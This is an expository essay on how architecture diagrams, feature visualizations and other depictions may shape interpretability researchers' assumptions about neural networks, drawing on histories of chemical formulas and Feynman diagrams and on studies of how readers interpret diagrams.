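# How diagrams and visual conventions shape researchers' intuitions about neural network internals

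## Neural networks, and how diagrams shaped other sciences

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good. The people who run this procedure do not design the program's inner steps and cannot simply read them afterward. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its outputs.

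Neural network researchers spend much of their time making and looking at pictures. They draw a network's parts as circles or boxes joined by arrows, generate images to which one part responds strongly, colour in the words that mattered to an answer, and plot spaces of thousands of dimensions on a flat page. These depictions leave out most of the network's numbers, and whoever makes them has to choose a shape for what remains. That choice may lead researchers to suppose, for example, that a circle stands for a meaningful unit or that an arrow marks a route that information takes. Whether it does is a question about researchers as much as about networks. Historians of chemistry and physics have studied the same question for longer, using older diagrams.

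### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network arranges its numbers in layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and it holds a single number for each input. The network computes that number by multiplying each number in the previous layer by a weight, which is set during training, and adding the results. For example, a toy network's input might be a picture of two pixels, the left with brightness 3 and the right with brightness 1. Neuron A, with weights 1 and −1, then holds 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, and neuron B, with weights 1 and 1, holds 4. Many networks then replace any negative sum with zero, because without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. An output unit with weight 2 on A and weight 1 on B gives 2 × 2 + 4 = 8.

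An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network holds for a given input. Here A's activation is 2 and the layer's activation is the list (2, 4). A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally. Neuron A tracks how much brighter the left pixel is than the right, so that difference is a feature with its own neuron.

The brightness of the left pixel by itself is also a feature, but neither neuron represents it alone. As long as the left pixel is the brighter one, A and B add up to twice its brightness (2 + 4 = 2 × 3). The feature lies along a direction, a fixed pattern across several neurons. On graph paper, it can be drawn like any other feature, as an arrow, in this case pointing equally along A and B. Someone who instead sees the layer drawn as two circles marked A and B will naturally ask what each neuron means, and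 has nowhere to write "left brightness".

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation and observes the effect on the output. If the researcher sets A to 0 and leaves B at 4, the output falls from 8 to 4. This establishes that the output depends on A for this picture, which the researcher could not have learned by only watching A.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into pieces, roughly words, and keeps a list of activations at each position. Attention heads copy information from some positions to others. Suppose a head at the word "it" gives "dog" a weight of 0.9 and "ball" a weight of 0.1, and one activation is 10 at "dog" and 0 at "ball". The head then adds 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to a running sum at "it", called the residual stream.

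### Drawings that travel and formulas that chemists rearrange

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1986), in *Visualisation and Cognition*, sought a simple explanation of what is special about modern science in the papers and drawings that scientists pass to one another. He rejected the idea that a more rational kind of mind had appeared in the sixteenth century. He called these papers and drawings immutable mobiles. Hoeppe (2019), in *Medium, calculation, play*, summarizes that they circulate well because they stay the same as they travel, people elsewhere can read them, and people can combine them. For example, someone who has seen neither coast can lay two coastal maps drawn to the same scale side by side and join them.

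Hoeppe objects that the notion does not distinguish a hand-drawn map from a machine-generated graph. The difference matters for neural networks because a person draws an architecture diagram by convention, while software computes a heat map from activations. Both fit in a slide deck, but they can mislead for different reasons.

The historian of chemistry Ursula Klein uses the term "paper tool" for a notation that scientists manipulate on paper to produce new results. Her main case is the chemical formula, which the Swedish chemist Jacob Berzelius introduced in 1813, using letters for elements and small whole numbers for proportions. In *Experiments, Models, Paper Tools* (2003), Klein rejects the view that these formulas were only a convenient shorthand.

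The clearest example concerns ordinary alcohol. In the 1830s the leading chemists agreed on its overall composition, which they wrote, with the atomic and molecular weights of the day, as C8H12O2. They disagreed about its parts. Klein (2005), in *Chemische Formeln und die Entstehung der modernen organischen Chemie*, sets out how three of them split the same formula:

| Chemist | Split of C8H12O2 | Proposed parts |
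|---|---|---|
| Dumas, 1827 | C8H8 + H4O2 | a known gas (now ethylene) and water |
| Berzelius, 1833 | C8H12 + O2 | a hypothetical building block and oxygen |
| Liebig, 1834 | C8H10O + H2O | a hypothetical building block and water |

Every row adds up to the same total, so chemists could not use the measured composition to choose between them. Only Dumas's gas had been isolated. Liebig and Berzelius had each moved a few letters across a plus sign and obtained a building block that chemists could then look for. The notation made this easy. It also required little theory in advance because, as Klein points out, a chemist could let the letters and numbers mean slightly different things in different contexts.

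All three splits assume that alcohol has exactly two parts. This assumption predates the formulas, so the plus sign in them did not create it. The French chemist Thenard had argued from experiments in 1808, five years before Berzelius published his notation, that ethers form from two components, as salts do. The formulas let chemists turn this older assumption into rival, detailed models. Dumas then repeated some of Liebig's experiments with alcohol and chlorine, and in 1834 he introduced the concept of substitution, in which one element takes another's place in a compound. By about 1840 this concept had made the dispute over two-part models irrelevant. Klein finds it ironic that the concept grew out of that dispute. She also holds that the mistaken models were useful while they lasted, because they gave chemists a reason to combine exact analysis, the study of reactions and work with formulas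 on paper.

In *Paper tools* (2019), the philosopher Robert Crease traces the idea from Klein to later historians, who applied it to the periodic table and to the physicist Richard Feynman's diagrams. Feynman's diagrams are the better comparison for neural networks, because detailed records exist of who learned to draw them, from whom, and what they did afterward.

### Feynman's diagrams

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how light and electrically charged particles interact. In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, short-lived particles of light that carry the force. The electrons can exchange any number of photons, and to calculate how likely they are to scatter, a physicist has to add up the contributions from every possibility. Each additional photon brings in a factor of about 1/137, so the first few terms should be enough. But the historian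 David Kaiser recounts in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) that this approach had stalled by the Second World War. Calculations beyond the simplest terms gave infinite answers. The algebra was also unwieldy. In the mid-1930s, a student of Werner Heisenberg attempted just the first round of corrections and found hundreds of terms, with single contributions running over four or five lines.

Feynman drew each possibility as a small diagram and gave a rule for turning the diagram into a formula. In Kaiser's simplified notation, each virtual electron line from point x to point y contributes a factor B(x,y), each virtual photon line contributes C(x,y), and each vertex, where two electron lines meet a photon line, contributes eD, where e is the electron's charge. Integrating, or adding up over all the places where the virtual particles could be, produces an amplitude, a number whose squared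 size gives a probability.

Take an electron that an electromagnetic field deflects. The simplest diagram has one vertex and no virtual particles, so its contribution is just eD. In the next one the electron emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0, and reabsorbs the photon at point 2. That makes three vertices, two virtual electron lines and one virtual photon line, and the rule gives

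e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2).

At the next level, there are seven distinct diagrams. A physicist who has drawn all seven has a complete list of the terms, each with its integral, and no longer has to search pages of algebra for missing ones. Few drawings of neural networks convert into a calculation this way, except those in some formal diagram languages.

Feynman presented the method in the spring of 1948 to a private meeting of 28 theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania, and the talk went badly. Julian Schwinger of Harvard had spent most of the day presenting his own method, which used no diagrams, and Feynman started late and rushed. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller interrupted to ask how the drawings fitted with established principles, and others asked what rules, if any, governed them. The confusion continued after the meeting. Hans Bethe, a world expert on QED and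 Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, had to ask repeatedly for coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers were writing to each other to find out why they each got a different answer to supposedly the same calculation.

Freeman Dyson supplied the missing rules. He had talked with Feynman through much of 1948 and with Schwinger for part of that summer, and he proved that their methods and that of the Japanese physicist Tomonaga Sin-itiro were mathematically equivalent. He derived the diagrams from first principles, wrote step-by-step instructions for translating them into mathematical expressions, and showed how to remove the infinities from any QED calculation. His two papers appeared months before Feynman's.

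Even so, the diagrams spread through personal contact rather than print. Dyson arrived at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the autumn of 1948 and taught them to the young theorists there, who were sharing a single office because of a building delay. The theorists then took jobs around the country and taught their own students. Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton postdocs, and the students and colleagues they trained, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the authors who had not learned from Dyson or one of his apprentices had dealt with Feynman directly. At the University of Pennsylvania, which had nobody from this network, a student who wanted to use the diagrams for a dissertation was advised to change topic or leave graduate school, although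 detailed instructions had been in print for years.

The spread of Feynman's diagrams does not fit well with Latour's account, in which mobiles travel well because they do not change. The diagrams spread poorly without a teacher and changed wherever they arrived. Students at Cornell came to draw them differently from students at Columbia or Rochester, depending on their mentors and the problems they worked on.

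The diagrams worked very well for the calculations Feynman had designed them for. Two of the Princeton postdocs, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used them to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism as 1.001147, in units where the older theory gave exactly 1. Eight years later, other physicists found algebraic mistakes in the work, but correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place. Yet fewer than 20 per cent of the diagram articles in the *Physical Review* in those years did this sort of calculation. More than half applied the diagrams to nuclear particles, where the reason for trusting them fails. In QED, a diagram with more vertices matters less because each extra exchange multiplies its contribution by about 1/137. For nuclear forces, experiments put the corresponding number somewhere between 7 and 57, so complicated diagrams outweigh simple ones and stopping after a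 few terms makes no sense. Feynman himself warned Enrico Fermi in 1951: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!"

Physicists kept drawing Feynman diagrams. Some used them to sort the new particles that accelerators were producing, which Kaiser likens to botanical classification, and some took them as pictures of collisions. In the early 1960s, a group around Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley tried to build a new theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams, to replace quantum field theory, the framework from which Dyson had derived them. Chew called that framework "sterile", according to Smeenk's *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book on the subject. He wanted to work directly with the S-matrix, the set of amplitudes that connect what goes into a collision with what comes out. Physicists had no sound rule for calculating nuclear forces with diagrams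 until 1973, when one came from quantum chromodynamics, which is itself a quantum field theory.

### Taking the lines for things

Physicists kept using the diagrams where the rule no longer applied, and Kaiser attributes this partly to reification, which means treating an element of a drawing as a thing in the world. Physicists came to see a line that stands for a factor in an integral as the path of a particle. Their training encouraged this, because the Princeton postdocs often set homework in which students only had to draw the right diagrams, without translating them into mathematics.

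Feynman and his contemporaries disagreed about what his diagrams represented. In an interview for American Scientist's *Richard Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser says that Feynman took them to show what really happened in the quantum world, while Dyson stressed their use in calculation and Schwinger avoided them. *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*, a reconstruction of Feynman's manuscripts, supports this account of Feynman, finding that he used the diagrams to define and develop physical models and that Dyson later supplied the systematic rules. The disagreement continues. According to Weingarten (2025), in *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams*, most philosophers of physics deny that a single diagram can represent a physical process, since it is one term in an approximation, but physicists still use single diagrams that way in teaching and in prominent research papers.

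Kaiser (2005), in *Drawing Theories Apart*, uses unusually rich evidence, including archives, interviews and more than five hundred articles from the period. This evidence is very good on who learned the diagrams and from whom, but weaker on how the diagrams affected anyone's thinking. Smeenk presses this point, finding it hard to separate the contribution of the drawings from that of the underlying mathematics. Chew's programme also relied on complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, and Smeenk thinks it plausible that the main innovation lay there. He is also unpersuaded by the fact that textbooks show the diagrams long before they derive them, since the order of teaching need not match the order of ideas.

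Kaiser's own numbers may also make it hard to separate the diagrams' influence from other influences. If nearly everyone who used the diagrams had learned from the same small group, they shared teachers, favourite problems and a job market as well as a way of drawing. Physicists who had no working theory of nuclear forces may also have kept using the diagrams because they had nothing better. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson has asked whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman", but this is one physicist's recollection of a whole profession.

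### Interfaces as elements of thought

Neural network researchers have drawn on this history. Carter and Nielsen argued in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, published in the online journal *Distill* in 2017, that people absorb the basic operations of an interface until they think with them. An experienced Photoshop user can think of applying the clone stamp to a certain layer, a thought nobody could have had before the program existed. In their view, words, maps, algebra and Feynman diagrams entered human thinking the same way.

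Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts, in which a network turns a list of 40 numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter. Subtracting the average list for some ordinary fonts from the average list for some bold ones gives a direction, which they call the bolding vector. Adding a little of this vector to any font's list makes that font bolder, and this is an intervention in the sense above. Someone who works with the tool learns to treat boldness as a single quantity to add or take away.

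Carter and Nielsen saw no reason in advance why the same vector should make every font bold, since designers embolden letters with serifs quite differently from letters without. A slider's label can also leave out some of what its vector changes. Carter and Nielsen relate that a "smile" vector in some face-generating networks also made faces look more feminine, because a larger share of the women than of the men in the training pictures were smiling.

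Carter and Nielsen argue that physicists came to find Feynman's version of QED more powerful than Schwinger's, even though the two are provably equivalent. It follows that a representation can matter without adding any content. They support this with an anecdote from James Gleick's biography of Feynman. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who once spent a semester in Schwinger's house, liked to say that he had searched it for hidden Feynman diagrams and found none, though one room was locked. Their broader claim that interfaces change how people think rests on examples, since they did not measure anyone's thinking before and after using an interface.

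### When psychologists tested a persuasive picture

Psychologists have measured such an effect in a related case, the coloured brain scan. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 undergraduates three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each containing a bad inference. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical skill. Every student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same result and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. The articles with brain images scored reliably higher than those with bar graphs or text alone.

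A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain image again had the stronger effect, but the difference was small, and the reported t statistic of 1.85 is significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image. Those who saw the image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The effects were small to medium by the usual convention, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

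Other scholars cited McCabe and Castel's finding widely and often exaggerated it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the finding but could not reproduce it. They then repeated the third experiment, which had shown the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 students, schoolchildren, members of the public and paid online workers. Only one repetition, with 68 participants, was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. When they pooled their data with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the 0.26 points McCabe and Castel had reported.

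The same team then repeated a different well-known experiment, in which irrelevant neuroscience wording made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying, and found the effect again. Across the original study and five repetitions, the wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. Michael and colleagues suggest that the image may have added so little because the article's neuroscience language had already swayed its readers. If something similar holds for drawings of networks, the label beside a picture ("dog detector", "smile") may persuade more than the picture does.

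These experiments do not refute Kaiser, because they tested people who read one article for a few minutes, while the physicists at Princeton drew diagrams every day for years. The repetitions also left out McCabe and Castel's first design, in which each student could compare the three formats. Still, ten repetitions found almost no effect from brain images, even though their power had seemed obvious to many clever people. That is a reason to be at least as suspicious of claims that a diagram came to dominate a research field's thinking.

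### Questions for each depiction

Dyson proved that Feynman's and Schwinger's approaches were mathematically equivalent, so whatever changed when physicists switched to Feynman's diagrams had to do with what they found easy. Similarly, no experiment on a neural network can favour one of two equivalent depictions over the other. A new depiction that isn't equivalent to the old one implies a new claim about the network, which researchers can test with interventions.

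An account of a diagram's influence should include both the questions it made easier to ask and those it made harder. Chemists with a formula in front of them could ask where to put the plus sign, and drawing neurons as circles makes it easy to ask what each neuron means. The question about the left pixel in the toy network is an example of one that became harder to ask.

A researcher who writes "we used to think of it this way, and then we drew it differently" gives real evidence that a drawing changed their thinking, though only about one person or group, and usually in hindsight. Experiments on people can show whether a drawing shifts the participants' judgement, but the participants may be students rather than researchers. Tests on models can show that a supposition was false, but not that a drawing led anyone to believe it.

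The change may have other explanations. New mathematics may have arrived with the new diagram, as complex analysis did in Chew's case. A few energetic teachers may have spread both the drawing and the research programme. The idea may be older than the notation, as the two-part theory of ethers was. With neural networks, better software or larger models could also redirect research without a new diagram.

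## Circles, arrows and boxes: drawing the architecture

A network's architecture consists of its layers, what each one computes and where the results go. Researchers usually draw it as circles or boxes joined by arrows. They drew networks much like this before anyone had built one, and over the decades they have used similar marks for quite different things.

### From nerve cells to boxes

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell. In the magazine *Noema*, the artist and designer Philipp Schmitt describes their hand-drawn neurons as connected triangles that recall the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's intricate drawings of brain tissue. McCulloch and Pitts left out the anatomical detail, which gave them a standard part that anyone could recombine into new circuits.

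*Kernelled Connections* (2020), Michael Eby's online essay in Triple Ampersand on the history of neural networks, describes a neuron that either fires or does not, and fires only when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. For example, a neuron with two incoming lines and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs fire. If one input means "the light is on" and the other means "the door is open", the neuron means "the light is on and the door is open". Every neuron in a drawing like this stands for something, because the person who draws the circuit decides what the inputs mean.

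The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned from examples. The hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and 8 response units. Small motors turned the dials that set how strongly each association unit influenced each response unit. The builders wired the sensors to the association units more or less at random to avoid building in a bias, so nobody had chosen what any association unit would respond to. Rosenblatt also gave the units a smaller role than the connections in his theory. According to Eby, he rejected the idea that the brain stores something like images of what it has sensed, and held that memory consists of stronger and weaker connections.

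The Mark I perceptron's wiring is hard to draw. Each association unit took input from up to 40 sensors, so the first stage alone could have 20,480 wires. A legible figure has to show a few units in place of hundreds, with a line for each connection whatever its strength. According to Schmitt, Rosenblatt's team tried several kinds of diagram, and his published drawings have organic strokes and cell-like shapes, although the "retina" is square. The Mark I also sent signals back from the response units to the association units. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and prose about Rosenblatt, reproduces a 1960 drawing of a pair of perceptrons. The poem beside it contains the line "Feed-back loops not shown", which reads like a note copied from the drawing. Without those loops, all the signals in the drawing would run one way.

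In 1959 Oliver Selfridge described a rival design, Pandemonium, as a crowd of demons. Each demon shouted when it recognized its assigned letter, and a decision demon listened to the shouting. Each unit had a meaning by design, as in McCulloch and Pitts's circuits.

The next addition was the hidden unit, which is neither an input nor an output. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that a perceptron with a single trainable layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding one hidden unit makes this possible. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays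 off.

*Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published in 1986, popularized both networks with hidden units and backpropagation, a method for training them. The typical drawing from this period is a layered graph, with a row of circles for the inputs, one or more rows for the hidden units, a row for the outputs, and arrows from each row to the next. It leaves out the cell-like outlines of earlier drawings, and it also leaves out training. Backpropagation goes backward through the connections to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, but the arrows point only forward.

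In the "exclusive or" network, the hidden unit has an obvious meaning, which is that both inputs are on. Small examples like this may have led readers to expect hidden units in general to have obvious meanings. But the researchers who did most to spread the layered graph also argued against interpreting each circle separately. One of the main ideas in their 1986 volumes was distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

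A layer in a modern network can have thousands of neurons, so authors now tend to draw a box for a whole layer or operation, as in the 2017 figure that introduced the transformer. A single arrow may stand for a long list of numbers. According to *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021), such figures contain names of operations, sizes of layers, bits of mathematics and sometimes an example input that the reader can follow through the system. Authors usually leave out the loss function, which measures how bad an output is and which training is meant to reduce. They think hard about it but write it as an equation in the text. They also rarely draw what the network represents internally, and use labels instead.

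Schmitt thinks the change from organic strokes to flowcharts reflects a field that has distanced itself from the brain. That may be true, but networks also became too large to draw neuron by neuron, and researchers in every science stopped drawing figures by hand. Schmitt adds that the biological associations have disappeared from the vocabulary too, which is hard to reconcile with the continued use of "neuron" and "attention".

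### What a circle stands for

A circle in a layered graph may not stand for anything by itself, even in a layer of only two neurons. Readers can easily assume that each circle does, as it did for McCulloch and Pitts.

Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent two concepts: A, that a text is about food, and B, that it is a question. Concept A raises the activation of both neurons by 1. Concept B raises the activation of neuron 1 by 1 and lowers that of neuron 2 by 1.

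| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither neuron represents either concept by itself. Neuron 1 has the same value for a statement about food as for a question about the weather, and neuron 2 is 0 whether both concepts are absent or both are present. But the sum of the neurons is always twice A and their difference is always twice B, so a unit in the next layer can recover A exactly with weights of ½ and ½, or B with weights of ½ and −½.

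A researcher labeling the circles might look for the texts that activate neuron 1 most strongly. These are questions about food, so the researcher might label it "asking for a recipe", a concept the network does not use. Intervening on one circle is also misleading. A question about food gives the activation (2, 0), and setting neuron 1 to 0 gives (0, 0), which removes both concepts. To remove only the food concept, the researcher has to subtract 1 from both neurons, which leaves (1, −1), the pattern for a question about something else.

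The same network can also be drawn with one circle labelled A and another labelled B, if the weights before and after the layer change to match. Every input still gives the same output, so the two drawings are equivalent, as Feynman's and Schwinger's methods were. The original circles correspond to the numbers the program happens to store.

This equivalence holds only if the network doesn't apply an operation to each neuron separately. If it replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, a question about the weather becomes (1, 0) instead of (1, −1), and the next layer receives half of A and half of B. A step like this gives individual neurons a special status, which is a reason to ask what each of them responds to. So the example proves only that a network can keep concepts apart without giving any of them its own neuron. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks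 do this, and researchers have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

### What a layer does

A layered diagram also makes it easy to suppose that each layer is a stage of processing. This is true in the sense that the computer must calculate the numbers in one layer before those in the next. But the rows also resemble an assembly line, where each station finishes a recognizable job and passes on the result. In a network that labels photographs, the jobs might be finding edges, then shapes, then objects.

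The arithmetic doesn't require a network to divide its work neatly between layers. For example, a network with two layers of one neuron each could multiply its input by 6 using weights of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 6 and 1. The drawing is the same each time, although with 6 and 1 the second layer only copies what it receives. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final output, and an untidy division of work can produce the same output as a neat one. To find out how a real network divides its work, researchers have to look inside it or remove layers and see what stops working.

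Marshall and colleagues found arrows in every diagram they surveyed. They suggest that researchers may understand the models as sequences of composed steps rather than as single objects that compute a function. They say this is not a deep claim about how anyone thinks, which would need an empirical study. The arrows may also simply show the order in which the program runs.

Labels may do more than arrows to make readers see a layer as a stage in a process. Marshall and colleagues note that authors often name a layer for its function, for example "embedding layer" above a block marked "BERT", the name of a particular language model. An unlabelled row of circles leaves the layer's function open, but a label like "attention" suggests one. This would fit the brain-image experiments, in which wording swayed readers more reliably than pictures did.

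### Diagrams in the humanities

Several humanities scholars have made broader claims about diagrams and machine learning, though they don't always mean drawings. In *Machine Learners* (2017), Adrian Mackenzie calls machine learning "a diagrammatic practice", in which people keep connecting and substituting lines, numbers, symbols and patches of colour. Martina Klausner, reviewing the book, explains that Mackenzie takes his idea of a diagram from the philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze. In this sense, a diagram is an abstraction of how something functions, so it can include equations and code.

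According to Klausner, Mackenzie learned the subject by working through technical literature, manuals and tutorials, and he used machine learning methods to analyse references to machine learning in scientific papers. This is good evidence about what a newcomer has to read and do. Eby draws on Mackenzie's book to explain why so many textbooks introduce the perceptron early. By training one on a simple logical operation, programmers get used to a way of working with data that they later apply to larger systems. A habit of thought could plausibly spread this way, as it could through the homework that physics students did with Feynman diagrams, but neither Mackenzie's book, as Klausner describes it, nor Eby's essay compares people who learned this way with people who did not.

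Klumbytė (2026), in *Machine Learning and Its Operational Diagrams*, treats algorithms themselves as diagrams that steer what a machine learns. One example, the nearest-neighbour method, classifies a new item by a vote among the known items closest to it. In Klumbytė's figure, the new item counts as a triangle if its three nearest neighbours vote and as a square if nine do. Whoever sets the number of voters therefore helps create the categories. Klumbytė connects this method to 1950s sociology about friendship between similar people. The other example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and Klumbytė connects it to Francis Galton's work on heredity and eugenics.

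Klumbytė bases the argument on the history of these two statistical methods and on an interpretation of how they work. Klumbytė lists neural networks among other operational diagrams but doesn't analyze them. Even for the two methods, the origin of an idea is weak evidence of what users today assume when they look at a plot.

Eby claims that today's neural networks grew from the perceptron, and relies on Rosenblatt's writings, the 1960 operators' manual for the Mark I and later histories. Eby matches the parts of a convolutional network, a common type for images, to those of the perceptron. The filters correspond to the sensors, the units after them to the association units, and the final layer to the response units.

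A sensor in the Mark I only registered light, while a filter is a small grid of trained weights that the network applies all over the image. The Mark I also had random connections from its sensors, while each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from one small patch. Box diagrams placed side by side leave out these differences, which makes the Mark I and a convolutional network look closely matched. Eby's documents are better evidence for Rosenblatt's influence on the 1986 volumes than for the part-by-part match.

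Schmitt claims that a network diagram shows how its creators think about cognition. He bases this on his reading of the symbolism in published figures and on his familiarity with a laboratory at New York University. He does not report asking the people who drew the figures what they had in mind.

### How researchers read architecture diagrams

A group at the University of Manchester did ask. The fullest account is by Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025), in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*. They began with 120 published diagrams, 20 chosen at random from each of six conferences on computer vision or language processing, and sorted them by appearance. They ended up with six overlapping groups:

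- labelled layers
- three-dimensional blocks
- diagrams built around an example picture
- diagrams built around an example text
- modular diagrams
- block diagrams

They then interviewed 12 people who read papers from these conferences and showed each person one diagram from every group. Nine were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and three were data scientists. The research team already knew all of them.

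Three of the 12 said they read a paper's diagram before its text, mainly to save time when deciding whether the paper was relevant. One looked at the diagram even before the abstract. Any assumptions these readers take from the diagram are therefore in place before they reach an equation.

The participants disagreed about what the diagrams are for. Each sorted cards naming possible uses, such as "memory aid" or "comparing to other systems", and picked about three as the most important. Eight chose "understanding how the system works", but no other use got more than five votes. For nine of the 12 uses, at least one participant said they never used a diagram that way. Marshall and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.121, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The participants agreed even less about which diagrams they liked, with a kappa of 0.094.

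Participants also disagreed about whether the number of circles in a layer meant anything. Some of the diagrams showed a layer as four or five circles, and ten participants commented on the number. Two took it literally, and one of them said, "If you have four, it means you have four." Four thought the number was arbitrary or unimportant, and three did not know or would have checked the text. The tenth said at one point that there must be many more than four and at another that the paper might explain it. One of the four who considered the number arbitrary or unimportant thought the authors had drawn four circles in one place and five in another to show that the sizes need not match.

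The layered graph may not always lead people to look for a meaning in each neuron, because someone who reads four circles as standing for several hundred numbers has little reason to ask what the third circle means. The arrows were no clearer than the circles. One participant praised a diagram for its "clear arrows and guidelines", while another complained that the same diagram lacked direction.

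The interviews give a few hints that diagrams influence thought. One participant noticed a small case of reification, saying that inconsistent colours were "making me think that those things are different while probably they are not". Another drew diagrams before, during and after building a system, and eight of the 12 used diagrams to understand the steps of a process, particularly when making their own. But Marshall and colleagues showed the diagrams without the papers they came from, and did not check whether anyone had understood them correctly. In their own work, the participants may rely on diagrams less, or more carefully, than they did in the interviews.

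These participants seem to have picked up network drawing on their own, unlike the physicists who learned Feynman diagrams from a teacher. Six had no set method, and three used the diagrams in papers they cited as a guide. Together they used 16 programs, and ten commented on the lack of a standard visual language. With so little agreement about how to draw a network, architecture diagrams probably haven't shaped the whole field's thinking in one direction.

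Marshall and colleagues turned the interviews into 12 guidelines for drawing networks. These included using only one type of arrow for the flow of information, showing the input and output of the whole system, and using colour only to carry meaning. They tested the guidelines on ten researchers, who each submitted their own diagram, read the guidelines and could then revise the diagram, which seven did. Each researcher then looked at four other people's systems. For each, they saw one version of the diagram, wrote down how the system worked, and then saw the other version and said which they preferred.

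The reader preferred the revised diagram in 14 of the 40 judgements, the original in 10 and neither in 16. Twelve of those 16 came from the three diagrams that nobody had revised. The difference between 14 and 10 was not statistically significant. Marshall and colleagues, using a slightly different count of 14 to 9, estimate that a study would need about 230 judgements with a clear preference to have a good chance of detecting an effect this size. Nine of the ten researchers still recommended the guidelines.

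The experiment also measured understanding by having each diagram's author score the readers' written explanations. Readers who rated a diagram highly tended to receive high scores for their explanations. However, the scoring was loose. For one diagram, all four readers wrote "I do not understand", and its author marked these as good answers.

The interviews and the experiment measure what people use a diagram for, what they take its marks to mean and which version they like. They do not measure whether a drawing affects the hypotheses researchers form about a network. To test that, someone could show two groups of researchers the same network, drawn as circles for one group and as boxes for the other, and record which experiments each group proposed.

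Marshall and colleagues also checked the guidelines against 119 diagrams from a 2017 language-processing conference. Papers whose diagrams followed at least 10 of the 12 guidelines tended to have more citations three years later. Among the 30 most-cited papers, five had diagrams that were not specific enough, compared with 17 of the 30 least-cited. Clearer diagrams may not have caused the extra citations, since careful authors may both draw and write better.

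In the final version, Marshall and colleagues cut the 12 guidelines to nine. One of those they dropped was "Use precision with care", a warning that some readers will take four circles to mean four units. Nine of the ten researchers in the experiment had wanted to keep it, but in the citation data, the most-cited and least-cited groups each had 15 papers out of 30 that broke it.

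## Images and example lists that show what a neuron responds to

A circle in an architecture diagram represents a neuron but doesn't show what it responds to. Since 2009, researchers have tried to show this with feature visualization, which searches for an image that activates one neuron as strongly as possible. For language models, they usually list the text passages that activate the neuron most. Both methods give each neuron its own picture or page, which makes it natural to assume that each neuron has one meaning. Feature visualization encouraged this assumption but also produced some of the best-known evidence against it.

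### From noise to an image

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It learned these categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To create an image that activates a chosen neuron, their program starts with random noise. It runs the image through the network and calculates whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the neuron's activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Most of the published images took 2,560 rounds.

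In the earlier two-pixel network, neuron A's activation is the left pixel's brightness minus the right's. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 10 and the program starts from noise, with 6 on the left and 4 on the right. It brightens the left pixel and darkens the right until they reach 10 and 0. The resulting image, white beside black, is a fair picture of what A responds to, but it doesn't show that A also has an activation of 5 when the pixels are 10 and 5, or 7 and 2.

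A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so researchers usually treat the neurons that share a filter as a single unit and search for an image that activates them together.

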